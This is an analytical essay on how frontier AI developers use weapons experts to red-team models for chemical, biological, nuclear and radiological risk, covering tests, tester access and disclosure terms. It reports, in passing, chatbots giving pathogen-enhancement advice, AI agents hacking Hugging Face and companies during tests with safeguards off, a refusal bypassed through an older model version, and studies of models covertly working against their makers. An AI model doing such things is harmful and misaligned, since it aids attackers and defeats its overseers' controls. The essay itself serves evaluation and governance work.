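Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and doubts that the safeguard does anything. AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* reports that she calls Anthropic's promise "security theater". She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never saw nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. But Phillips didn't see any secrets either, and a model that assembles public information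 well could be a problem without having read a classified page. Her objection is stronger if the main obstacle is getting the nuclear material, because then neither Claude nor the classifier makes much difference to a terrorist group.

Developers can consult nuclear experts despite the secrecy around weapon design by leaving that topic out. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, funded a series of workshops on nuclear security with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, which Austria's foreign ministry and the James Martin Center founded in 2010. Case Lackner and Kara (2025) explain the focus on security in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*. A terrorist group might manage to build a crude device from public information, so its main obstacle is getting nuclear material, which governments and operators mostly keep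 in guarded facilities. Specialists can discuss how a model might help someone steal that material or sabotage a nuclear power station without going into how a bomb works.

The workshops found that models would probably help an attacker most with choosing a target and planning, and less with the attack itself, because somebody still has to get into the best-protected sites. The main worry was that a model might be able to make sense of the enormous quantity of public paperwork about nuclear sites, such as licence applications and environmental reviews, which few attackers could do unaided. Some experts weren't sure that the newest models add much, since older software can also sift large amounts of data. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls its findings preliminary in *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) and concludes that AI is more likely to speed up existing threats than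 to create new ones.

Both write-ups lean towards giving the nuclear industry most of the work. Case Lackner and Kara conclude that responsibility will fall "disproportionately" on the people who protect nuclear sites, and the Forum suggests that strengthening those sites may make more sense than concentrating on what models can do. That conclusion suits AI companies, which paid for the workshops through the Forum. VCDNP's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2025) is presented as independent research, but it describes a panel at which Kara appeared as the Forum's AI safety manager.

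The reasoning is still partly sound. No developer can anticipate every way to attack every nuclear site in the world, and anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. But the excuse is weaker for a company that runs its model on its own servers, where it can see requests and block them.

The workshops produced no test that a developer could run. The Forum lists shared threat models, and tests that need no classified information, as future work. The workshops also excluded states that produce their own nuclear material, the case where Shaw and colleagues thought AI might matter most.

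The two projects therefore cover different dangers. NNSA's list consists of signs of weapons development, so the classifier would probably miss someone who asks only about a power station's guards and computer systems. A developer that also wants to cover theft and sabotage needs a second kind of adviser, who is easier to reach. The December 2025 panel in Vienna, which followed a half-day meeting on the same subject, included staff from the IAEA and from INTERPOL's unit on radiological and nuclear terrorism.

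Only government experts can advise a developer from knowledge of real weapon designs, and a developer can lose access to them for unrelated reasons. In 2026, during a dispute over military use of Claude, a National Nuclear Security Administration spokesperson told Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9* that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology. Such a review could end the testing of Claude even if everyone involved thought the testing was useful. A French or Chinese developer would presumably have to consult its own government.

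### Chemical weapons

A chemical weapons specialist knows which substances the Chemical Weapons Convention controls and, more usefully for a developer, what the controls leave out. The OPCW's advisers write that thousands of chemicals related to known agents may be about as lethal but fall outside the current limits. A developer that blocked only questions about listed chemicals would miss them. Specialists can also judge whether someone with an ordinary purpose would make a particular request, which is hard to tell from the chemistry alone.

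The OPCW is the obvious place to look for such people. It set up a temporary group of 15 advisers on AI, mostly from universities and industry, who worked through 2025 and published their final report in March 2026. Several of their 16 recommendations concern industry, and all of those are instructions to the OPCW rather than to companies. They ask it to:

- follow the development of automated laboratories and talk regularly to the people building them;
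- keep a list of companies that sell AI tools for planning how to make chemicals, especially tools that anyone can use without an identity check, and make those companies aware of the risks;
- build partnerships with AI developers, chemists and scientific journals;
- draw up a list of signs that someone is misusing AI, for national authorities to use.

None of the 16 recommendations calls for developers to consult the OPCW before releasing a model, or sets up a procedure for those that want to. They are advice to the OPCW's director-general and bind nobody. The advisers describe some measures for companies that sell chemistry software, including checks on users' identities and purposes, filters against prohibited chemicals, and tests for dangerous abilities before release. They took these partly from proposals about biology, and were thinking more of specialised tools than general chatbots.

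The list of warning signs could matter most to frontier developers, because a similar list from NNSA made the nuclear classifier possible. The OPCW's advisers suggest it might include unusual query patterns and anonymous access for sensitive questions. A company would see these in its own logs long before a government heard about them, so the OPCW should probably give the list to AI companies as well as to national authorities.

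The OPCW's group had uneven contact with the frontier developers. One of its 15 members and one of its invited speakers came from Google DeepMind, and IBM and Nvidia also supplied speakers. Nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic is listed as a member or speaker, though the group used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to help draft its report.

The OPCW isn't ready to test a frontier model itself. Its advisers urge it to hire data scientists and software engineers, whose expertise they call critical to taking full advantage of AI. Governments would have to decide whether it should ever help test companies' models. In *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation of the group's results, Hotchkiss and Mousannif stress that the advisers kept to science and left political considerations to the director-general and the member states.

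Companies have started hiring their own chemical weapons specialists. Konrad (2026), in *Why Are Two Of The Biggest AI Startups Hiring Chemical Weapons Experts?*, reported in January that Anthropic's advertisement for a chemical weapons and explosives manager called for a doctorate in chemistry or a similar subject. The Jerusalem Post reported that the job paid $245,000 to $285,000 and that OpenAI was offering up to $455,000 for a researcher on biological and chemical risks. According to Sofi, the Anthropic manager will design tests of what Claude can do with chemical weapons and explosives, and will run the company's response when it detects an escalation in suspicious queries.

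Anthropic has also advertised for "enforcement analysts" to stop users from getting this kind of help. The Next Web's *Anthropic's job ads read like a threat assessment* lists one post for radiological and nuclear harms and others covering chemicals and explosives. The company wants people with practical experience in fields like these who can also think like an attacker. These analysts monitor what users do with a model, while other staff or advisers decide before release whether it is dangerous. Someone who had worked as an analyst for a year would be well placed to advise on that decision.

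Sofi thinks these hires are late, and that frontier developers have concentrated on pandemics and given much less systematic attention to chemical weapons, improvised explosives and radiological devices, which are easier for a motivated attacker to obtain. Sofi writes that developers publish tests of whether a model could help cause a pandemic but do not typically describe whether it could help with a chemical attack.

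In the system card for Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, Anthropic reports that it did no dedicated red-teaming on chemical weapons and relied on monitoring and on filters that block the most serious content. It ran five automated tests for weapons risks, all on biology. Anthropic says it held no sessions with human experts in biology or chemistry because Opus 5 didn't go beyond an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5. Chemistry specialists did help test the later and stronger Claude Mythos 5.1, but its automated tests were again all on biology.

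A developer with only a few specialists can reasonably start with biological weapons because a disease, unlike a nerve agent, can spread from person to person. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that biological attacks could cause millions of casualties. But it isn't reasonable to assess only biological weapons, because smaller attacks that are easier to carry out might happen more often. A chemical attack on a crowded place could also meet California's definition of a catastrophic risk, so a large developer has a legal reason to assess chemical weapons even if it is more worried about pandemics.

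Radiological weapons seem to be the most neglected. The Vienna workshops left out sites that hold highly radioactive non-nuclear material to keep the subject manageable, although Case Lackner and Kara note that the same concerns apply to those sites. OpenAI's April 2025 framework set no threshold for radiological weapons. A developer seeking a specialist on dirty bombs would have very little published testing to build on.

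### Biological weapons

Biologists can tell a developer when its model is wrong, which its engineers usually can't. In the red-teaming of Claude Mythos 5.1, reviewers documented quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and yield and dose figures that turned out to be guesses. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught such errors more often, while users who didn't carried them forward. A software engineer grading the model's answers would be in the second group, and might rate the model as more dangerous than it is or miss an answer that would help an attacker.

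Many experts on these weapons work at universities, companies and non-profits, so a developer can consult them under an ordinary contract. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 shows how one company did this.

| Outside party | Contribution to the testing of Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|
| SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Helped build long virology tasks and a test of virology questions with images; supplied a test of whether a model can get past the safety checks of companies that make DNA to order |
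| Center for AI Safety, a non-profit | Built the image-based virology test with SecureBio |
| Deloitte, a consultancy, and Signature Science, a scientific contractor | Helped build the long virology tasks |
| Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company | Provided two tests of skill in analysing and designing biological sequences, one of them on a harmless virus that doctors use to deliver treatments |
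| Frontier Design Group | Ran an exercise on protecting a crop from an engineered disease |
| Individual specialists in chemical and biological defence, virology and biosecurity | Worked through attack scenarios with the model and scored its help |

Several of these organisations supplied a test that Anthropic then ran on its own model. They contributed expertise, but the arrangement is less independent than it may look in a list of partners, because the company still decides which tests to run, which version of the model to test and how to interpret the scores. Under the EU's code of practice, buying a test from a biosecurity group might not count as using an independent evaluator.

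Some of the tests also avoid dangerous material. The crop exercise asked teams to defend against a hypothetical plant disease, and Dyno's tests used harmless sequences. Such tests measure skills that a weapons project would also need, and their results are much safer to publish. But someone has to judge how far success at a harmless task carries over to a harmful one.

Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the virology questions, while the human specialists who had taken the test averaged 0.221. It also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 mark that Anthropic treats as notable.

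The biology specialists who worked with the model were less impressed. They gave it a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4 for how much it helped, which means that it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring subjects. Nobody gave it a 4, the score for help comparable to a world-leading expert's. They found it very strong on logistics and literature review, but it rarely came up with new ideas and kept returning to the same design whatever they asked.

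The chemists disagreed. Two rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable expert, while a third scored it 0, meaning it gave no useful information beyond textbooks and a simple web search. If Anthropic had hired only one of these three, it could have concluded either that the model was a capable adviser on chemical weapons or that it was useless. The scores alone don't show who was right, since the chemists may have asked about different things, or the third may have been harder to help. This is a good reason to consult several specialists on each type of weapon and publish the range of their answers, as Anthropic did here.

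The crop exercise raised a different doubt, about whether specialists are still as scarce as people assume. It paired five PhD biologists with experts in using language models and gave the teams 16 hours. Two teams had plant disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure.

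Five teams are too few to prove much, and Anthropic hasn't shown that the result would hold for a weapon. Specialists did notice a problem the model hadn't flagged, involving resistance genes that interfere with one another. But if a generalist with a model can nearly match a specialist, a weapons project might depend less on recruiting rare experts.

Anthropic uses a SecureBio test that measures whether a model can design pieces of a virus that would pass a DNA supplier's screening. Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for only one of ten viruses. Anthropic doubts that the scores mean much either way, because the marking can fail designs that might work and pass designs that wouldn't. It plans to drop the test from future system cards.

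All of this informs Anthropic's judgement on two thresholds. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, and applies safeguards accordingly. The second threshold covers new weapons, which a model crosses if it can stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 does not cross this second threshold.

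For the earlier Mythos 5, Anthropic called its decision on the second threshold "much less clear" than for previous models, and thought that a version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The biology specialists who tested both models rated Mythos 5.1 as no better than Mythos 5. This supports the decision on 5.1, but that decision then depends mostly on whether the one on Mythos 5 was right. When a judgement is this close, the choice of specialists could decide the outcome.

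Outsiders have started to check these decisions. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* system card, posted on the forum LessWrong, notes that the newest automated test for new weapons that MCNAIR knows of dates from May 2026. Models improve quickly, so within a few months a test may no longer separate a strong model from a dangerous one. An outside reviewer with only the published system card can point out this kind of problem but can't rerun the tests with the safeguards removed.

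Government teams such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation can do this if the developer gives them such a version. But the center has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders can't tell whether government scientists agree with SecureBio's tests or with Anthropic's panel.

### Employees, contractors, governments and treaty bodies

A large developer needs weapons experts on staff even if it also consults every kind of outside expert. Staff experts can test an unfinished model the day it becomes available, and they can advise the company on which outsiders to consult and what to ask them. At the salary Anthropic advertised, one specialist each for nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons would cost between $980,000 and $1.14 million a year in pay, or about 0.2% of revenue for a company just over California's $500 million threshold. Staff experts can't replace outsiders,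 because the company can overrule them and the EU code asks for independent external evaluators.

Contractors are well suited to biology, where many of the experts are free to work for any company. They also suit chemistry if the company hires enough of them to see how much they disagree. They are less useful for nuclear weapon design, because a contractor who still holds a clearance can't tell an uncleared company what is wrong with its model's answer.

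For weapon design, a developer realistically has to consult a government, which can also test a model on things that contractors are not allowed to access. In one exercise with US intelligence agencies, Anthropic's Mythos model found weaknesses in highly sensitive government computer systems within hours, an official said in AP's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). But a government that tests a model can also restrict it. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company complied by switching them off for all customers. A developer might reasonably hesitate to show officials everything its next model can do, even though the new federal vetting scheme is voluntary.

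Treaty bodies such as the OPCW and the IAEA can't yet test a model, so briefing them alone doesn't get a model assessed. They can offer a view independent of any single government, which matters to companies outside the United States, and they know what inspectors look for. A developer loses little by talking to them, and the OPCW's advisers have asked for such conversations.

All four options draw on the same small group of people. Case Lackner and Kara report that few experts know both nuclear security and frontier AI, and recommend regular, off-the-record meetings so the two fields can learn from each other. The Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit in the San Francisco area, runs a training programme for mid-career national security professionals. In *Two Black Boxes*, Murphy describes taking its first group to meet the AI industry there. Programmes like this help, but they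 take longer to produce people who can design a test than people who can follow the discussion.

The shortage is worse outside the companies. The Next Web reports that fewer than one in a hundred people with doctorates in AI go into government, and Sofi argues that no one in government matches the technical depth of the weapons specialists inside AI companies. The OPCW's advisers want it to hire AI engineers, but it will have to compete with the salaries Anthropic and OpenAI are offering. A developer that recruits a weapons scientist from a national laboratory gains a good adviser but may weaken the government team it will later ask for a second opinion.

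## When to bring experts in and on what terms

Experts can change more when a developer consults them early. While a company is still planning a model, a virologist can ask it to leave out part of the training data. A week before launch, the virologist can do little except recommend a delay, which the company has commercial reasons to refuse. Experts also need access to a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous questions, because otherwise they won't learn much about what it knows.

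### What experts can still change at each stage

Experts consulted at the planning stage can still influence what the model learns. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) proposes that companies share certain facts before a large training run, some with the public and some only with their governments. These include how much biological sequence data the model will train on and whether the company expects it to approach a risk threshold. A weapons expert who saw the plan could ask the company to remove some of the data and could help write the threat model, which describes who might misuse the model, for what, by which steps, and what now stops them. Belfield also proposes that companies state in advance which outside bodies will test the model, with what resources and for how many weeks. Anyone could then check whether the company kept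 to its plan.

Companies save copies of a model at intervals during training, and experts can test one of these early versions. OpenAI reported in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it gave early versions of its 2025 model o3 to the American and British government testing institutes. The British institute also tested an early version of the safeguards. At this point a company can still redesign a filter, add tests or train the model further. But the model keeps changing, so a reassuring result may not hold for the version the company releases.

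OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open-weight model from 2025, is a good example of advice that arrived in time. The company wanted to know how dangerous an attacker could make the model by retraining it on harmful material. Few outsiders have the equipment to run that experiment, so OpenAI asked outside experts to criticise its method instead. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the review took several weeks and changed the final experiment. Before releasing the model, OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

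Once the model is final, experts can see what the company is about to release, including its filters. There usually isn't time to retrain the model, but experts can still persuade the company to tighten a filter, block a topic or restrict some abilities to approved users.

Outside experts normally hand in scores and comments, and the company's staff decide whether to release the model. But staff may have follow-up questions that a written report doesn't cover, such as whether a tighter filter would be enough or whether to release the model only to hospitals. OpenAI's safety reviews are an obvious place to discuss these questions with the experts. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, the company reviews a model's safety before moving it from research to staff use, and again before release.

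After release, experts can study how people use the model, which no test reproduces. If the company runs the model on its own servers, it can act on their advice within days, but attackers may have had weeks to use the old version by then.

### Why "before release" is a weak deadline

Most promises and laws on testing set deadlines relative to the release date, but companies start using their models well before then. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April.

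If experts test a model for four weeks, the company spends three weeks improving a filter, and the experts need another week to check the new one, the process takes eight weeks. To finish by the announcement of Mythos Preview, the experts would have had to start by 10 February, two weeks before staff got access. Experts who started four weeks before the announcement, on 10 March, would have begun two weeks after staff got access and finished with no time left to fix problems.

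A deadline tied to release sometimes never arrives. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners and at that time had no plans to sell it generally. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because releasing them would help competitors. A company that promised to consult weapons experts only "before release" could use such a model every day for a year without consulting them.

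A model can pose a weapons risk even when only a company's own staff can use it. Some staff use versions without the public version's safety filters, and Delaney and colleagues list bioweapons development among the ways an employee or contractor could misuse one. Companies have also been careless with internal models. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off during the July 2026 test in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's models were also running without the usual monitoring when they hacked three companies during tests.

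Those incidents involved hacking, and the chance that any particular employee wants to make a pathogen is tiny, so a full expert review before anyone at the company can use a model would be excessive. It would also test a version of the model that will later change. A short check before most staff get access, followed by longer testing before release, seems a reasonable compromise.

California law partly supports consulting weapons experts when a developer decides whether to deploy a model. Delaney and colleagues point out that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to describe how they review their safeguards when deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally". Neither law sets a minimum standard for the review, but if a developer promised in its California framework to consult weapons experts at that point, the promise would be binding.

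OpenAI has moved its safety work earlier, though mainly to address a danger other than weapons proliferation. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's November document divides a model's life into research, internal use and external use. It assigns containment to the first stage and alignment testing and monitoring to the second, and introduces protection against misuse at the third. If OpenAI brings in its weapons experts in the same order, they will not be involved until external use.

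### How long testers get

Under the EU's code of practice, 20 business days is appropriate for most outside evaluations, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Testers have often had much less time. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 study of third-party assessment, reports that outsiders have rarely had access more than a few weeks before launch.

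In 2026, outside evaluators began making longer visits, called embedded assessments, in which they work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two, both involving METR, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms of a third, by the evaluator Apollo Research.

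| What the outsiders tested | Date | Reported time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | April 2025 | More than two weeks, for the tester who had longest | Future of Life Institute |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | One week | Charnock and colleagues, January 2026 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Three weeks, for METR | Delaney and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Less than a week, for Apollo and Britain's AI Security Institute | Charnock and colleagues, January 2026 |
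| Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents | March 2026 | Three weeks, for one METR employee | Charnock and colleagues, September 2026 |
| The agents behind OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in | July and August 2026 | Six days on site, for METR and Redwood Research | Charnock and colleagues, September 2026 |
| Whether OpenAI's models covertly work against the company | From November 2026 | Four months, for six people from Apollo | thezvi |

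None of the three embedded assessments concerned weapons. The longest, Apollo's, is about models that might deceive their makers. According to Charnock and colleagues' January paper, evaluators who have a model for three weeks or less can usually find obvious weaknesses but lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed. Such short access is a particular problem in biology, where a good test may need a specialist to work through a long laboratory task with the model, notice a plausible-looking mistake and try again.

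Companies' own answers about testing also need careful reading. xAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had commissioned no outside testing for dangerous capabilities before release. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI said it had, with a window of more than three weeks, but explained that it *intended* to share the model with organisations it preferred not to name.

### Access to a version that doesn't refuse

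A chatbot may decline a dangerous question because its developer trained it to refuse, or because a separate filter blocked the exchange. A "helpful-only" version answers harmful requests too, so testers can see what an attacker would get if the safeguards failed.

Before releasing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave a panel of specialists a helpful-only version, which lacks the usual safeguards. The specialists worked through their own biological scenarios end to end, then scored how much the model would help an expert and how much it would help a novice. Testers also need the version the public will get, with its safeguards on, because the helpful-only version lets them judge how bad a safeguard failure would be but not how likely it is.

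The wording matters when companies describe the access they give testers. In the 2025 survey, OpenAI said it had given some testers a helpful-only version of its model. Zhipu's highest level of access was a model with the safety filters off, which may still refuse requests because of its training. Testers of open-weight models should ideally be able to retrain them too, since an attacker can.

Developers have a fair reason to be careful about giving experts a helpful-only model, since a leaked copy would greatly help an attacker and a dishonest evaluator could misuse the model directly. Testing on the company's premises, with temporary accounts and a record of what each tester did, removes much of this risk. Weapons experts, who may already hold a government clearance, will be familiar with such restrictions.

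### Payment, secrecy and the right to publish

OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors in November 2025. It offers all of them compensation, either money or free use of its models, though some decline. It says compensation never depends on the results. That rules out the most direct kind of influence, but a consultant who hopes for another contract still has a reason to avoid displeasing the client. A company could weaken that incentive by hiring experts for several releases at once.

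The confidentiality terms cover what OpenAI tells the assessor, the assessor's own work, and the terms of the contract. Assessors may use their work for non-commercial research, but OpenAI must first approve any publication in writing. It also counts the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. If an expert's warning led OpenAI to shelve a model, the expert couldn't publish the evidence without OpenAI's permission. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it also has the final say over what goes into its system cards.

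OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts, and it has let METR, Apollo and others publish reports of their own. Information hazards make some review necessary for weapons-related findings, but the company that decides which findings are too dangerous to publish may also want to withhold embarrassing ones.

In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the company a narrow right to remove sensitive information. The evaluators would keep control of the text and state whether the cuts affect their conclusions. Charnock and colleagues also want one senior employee to be formally responsible for answering the findings, with serious or unresolved concerns going to the board. The company would then publish which recommendations it intends to adopt and how. OpenAI's treatment of the gpt-oss reviewers came close to this.

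Apollo's terms at OpenAI adopt part of the idea. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. The rule is stricter for what Apollo learns in conversations with staff, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

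OpenAI named four assessors, Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November 2026. Sam Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the programme falls short of that. She said the assessors' access is very narrow, only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

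Von Arx seems right that this is less than an employee gets, but it is more than weapons experts have had in any of the arrangements described here.

### The scientists who thought the fixes were too weak

David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University who has advised the US government on biological threats, tested a chatbot for its maker in the summer of 2025. It told him how to make a notorious pathogen resist treatment and how to release it. He thought the safeguards the company added after his warning were insufficient. He had signed a confidentiality agreement and couldn't name the company.

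The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (April 2026) draws on more than a dozen chatbot conversations that several scientists shared. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, supplied some of them. He wants the companies to block much more biological information and share it only with approved users. Esvelt has a reputation in his field for dire warnings, but a scientist in the Midwest had a similar worry after Google's Deep Research tool wrote instructions for a virus. The instructions contained errors, but he thought they could still have significantly helped someone with bad intentions.

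Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the conversations didn't contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google said its biologists had judged Esvelt's examples to be harmless public information, and that its newest models would refuse the more serious requests. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic said there was an "enormous difference" between plausible-sounding text and what someone would need to act. She added that Anthropic already accepts that Claude will refuse some harmless biology questions.

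Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in Manhattan, doubted that an amateur could build a virus from a chatbot's instructions, but worried about experienced people using a chatbot. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons specialist, thought some logistical advice could help skilled biologists. The companies' reply is therefore fairly convincing about novices but less so about professionals.

It also doesn't answer Relman's complaint that the fixes were weak. The public can't judge whether he was right, because his agreement keeps the product he tested secret, and the company can't defend its fixes without identifying itself. A written reply to his findings, with the dangerous details removed, would have given both Relman and the company something to cite.

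A fix can fail even when a company listens to an expert. Esvelt said that Anthropic had changed Claude's filters so that Claude would refuse to discuss a particular threat to crops. When the newspaper's reporters asked about the same microbe, Claude refused and suggested switching to an older version, which discussed it in detail. Sanderford said that Anthropic offers the older versions on purpose because they are less likely to give harmful information. That may be true on average, but it wasn't in this case, and Anthropic would probably have caught the problem by asking Esvelt to check the fix.

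### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside experts learn a lot from employees, who know which tests went badly and what the company left out. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it had dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, and gave no details of what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

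The other two gave different accounts. Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking its intellectual property. He denies leaking any. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Wang said the stated reason was her access to an executive's email, which she had once needed for work and couldn't get IT staff to remove.

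OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that they did so more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluation group. The company said in the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". METR declined to comment.

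Public information doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI hasn't said what information the researchers mishandled, and it may have legal reasons not to. The three different stated reasons could reflect three real violations, or they could be pretexts, as the researchers believe. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to drop METR, which hasn't happened so far. In November METR became one of the four embedded assessors, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will run two assessments.

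The firings may affect other employees in the same way regardless of who is right. An engineer who has read about Korbak will hesitate to tell a visiting virologist that a test seemed too easy. In an open letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, called this request a key early test. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

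One advantage of the approved list of contacts, which critics dislike, is that employees on it know they are allowed to talk. Anyone else who approaches Apollo must wait while Apollo informs OpenAI, which will discourage people who have something awkward to report.

### A specimen agreement

The terms below are an invented example for a developer that keeps its model on its own servers and is consulting outside biologists. A lawyer would need to fill in many of the details.

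1. The experts comment on the threat model and the planned tests before training ends. They get a working version for five business days before most staff can use it, and the release candidate for at least 20 business days.
2. They test one version without refusals or filters, and the version that the public will get.
3. If the company changes the model substantially after the tests, they get five more business days.
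4. The company pays a fixed fee, whatever they find and whether or not it releases the model.
5. The experts keep dangerous details and trade secrets confidential. They may always disclose that they took part, for how long and with what access, and whether they agree with the published summary. Nothing stops them from reporting an urgent danger to the authorities.
6. The company has 15 business days to request cuts to their report and gives a reason for each. The experts may say whether the cuts matter.
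7. A named executive with the power to delay the release answers every finding in writing before the release. The board receives the findings and the answers.
8. The company tells its staff in writing what they may discuss with the experts, and doesn't punish anyone for staying within those limits.
9. The experts check each fix that follows from their findings, including on older versions that remain available.

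Point 5 burdens the company least, because a sentence such as "I tested this model for 12 days and think the summary is too optimistic" doesn't help anyone make a weapon.

A consultation held for show usually has signs that an outsider can spot. The company announces the launch date before the experts start. The system card names impressive organisations but omits how many days they had and which version they used. It presents the model's refusals as evidence that the model lacks dangerous knowledge. The experts fill in a survey and get no reply, and their contract bars them from saying whether they were satisfied.

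Any one of these can have an innocent explanation, and sometimes experts find nothing that needs changing. A developer that took the advice seriously should still be able to say who read it, when, and what that person decided.

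## How to assess what a model adds to a weapons effort

Weapons experts can tell a developer what usually stops people from building a weapon, but the developer still has to measure how much its model changes that. It does this in six steps: it writes a threat model, tests the model's knowledge and ability to troubleshoot, runs controlled trials with people, tests the safeguards, compares the results with a capability threshold, and decides whether and how to release the model. In practice the steps overlap, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, and a developer can often skip the expensive trials if cheaper tests show that a model is weak.

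### Writing the threat model

The threat model defines which attackers the tests represent. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon did this for an unreleased model. The threat model assumed attackers with a little scientific training. Volunteers for the biological part needed at least one college course in a relevant subject but couldn't have finished a degree in it. The nuclear part had no minimum and allowed at most two courses in nuclear science. In most scenarios the attackers aimed to cause 100 or more casualties, while the nuclear scenario involved obtaining and moving nuclear material.

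These choices limit what the results mean. A trial of people with one or two college courses tells Amazon nothing about a trained chemist.

A threat model also splits an attack into stages, so the developer can see which ones it can test. The five stages below come from Bajema and Zarka's *Revolution or Evolution?* (2025), a report for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. The tests are only examples.

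| Stage | What stops most people now | How a developer could test the model's help |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Finding and understanding scattered research | Knowledge questions and literature tasks |
| Acquisition | Controlled materials, and suppliers who check their customers | Exercises with harmless orders |
| Production | Hands-on skill | A laboratory trial with a harmless substitute |
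| Weaponisation | Practical difficulties on which little data exists | Mostly expert judgement |
| Delivery | Unpredictable conditions and the risk of getting caught | Written plans that experts grade |

A threat model covers only the routes its writers thought of. The experts whom Bajema and Zarka interviewed also complained that risk analysts overestimate how inventive attackers are, when most stick to methods they already know. They added that information about biological weapons has become easier to find over three decades, but few non-state groups have acted on it. No test of a model can show whether anyone intends an attack, so a developer should state plainly that it assumes somebody wants to carry one out.

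### Testing knowledge and troubleshooting

Automated question sets are the cheapest tests and are most useful for clearing weak models. If a new model consistently scores below an older one the developer has judged safe, it probably doesn't need a trial with people. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) made this kind of comparison for a Meta programming model, which scored at or below three other open models on chemical and biological tests.

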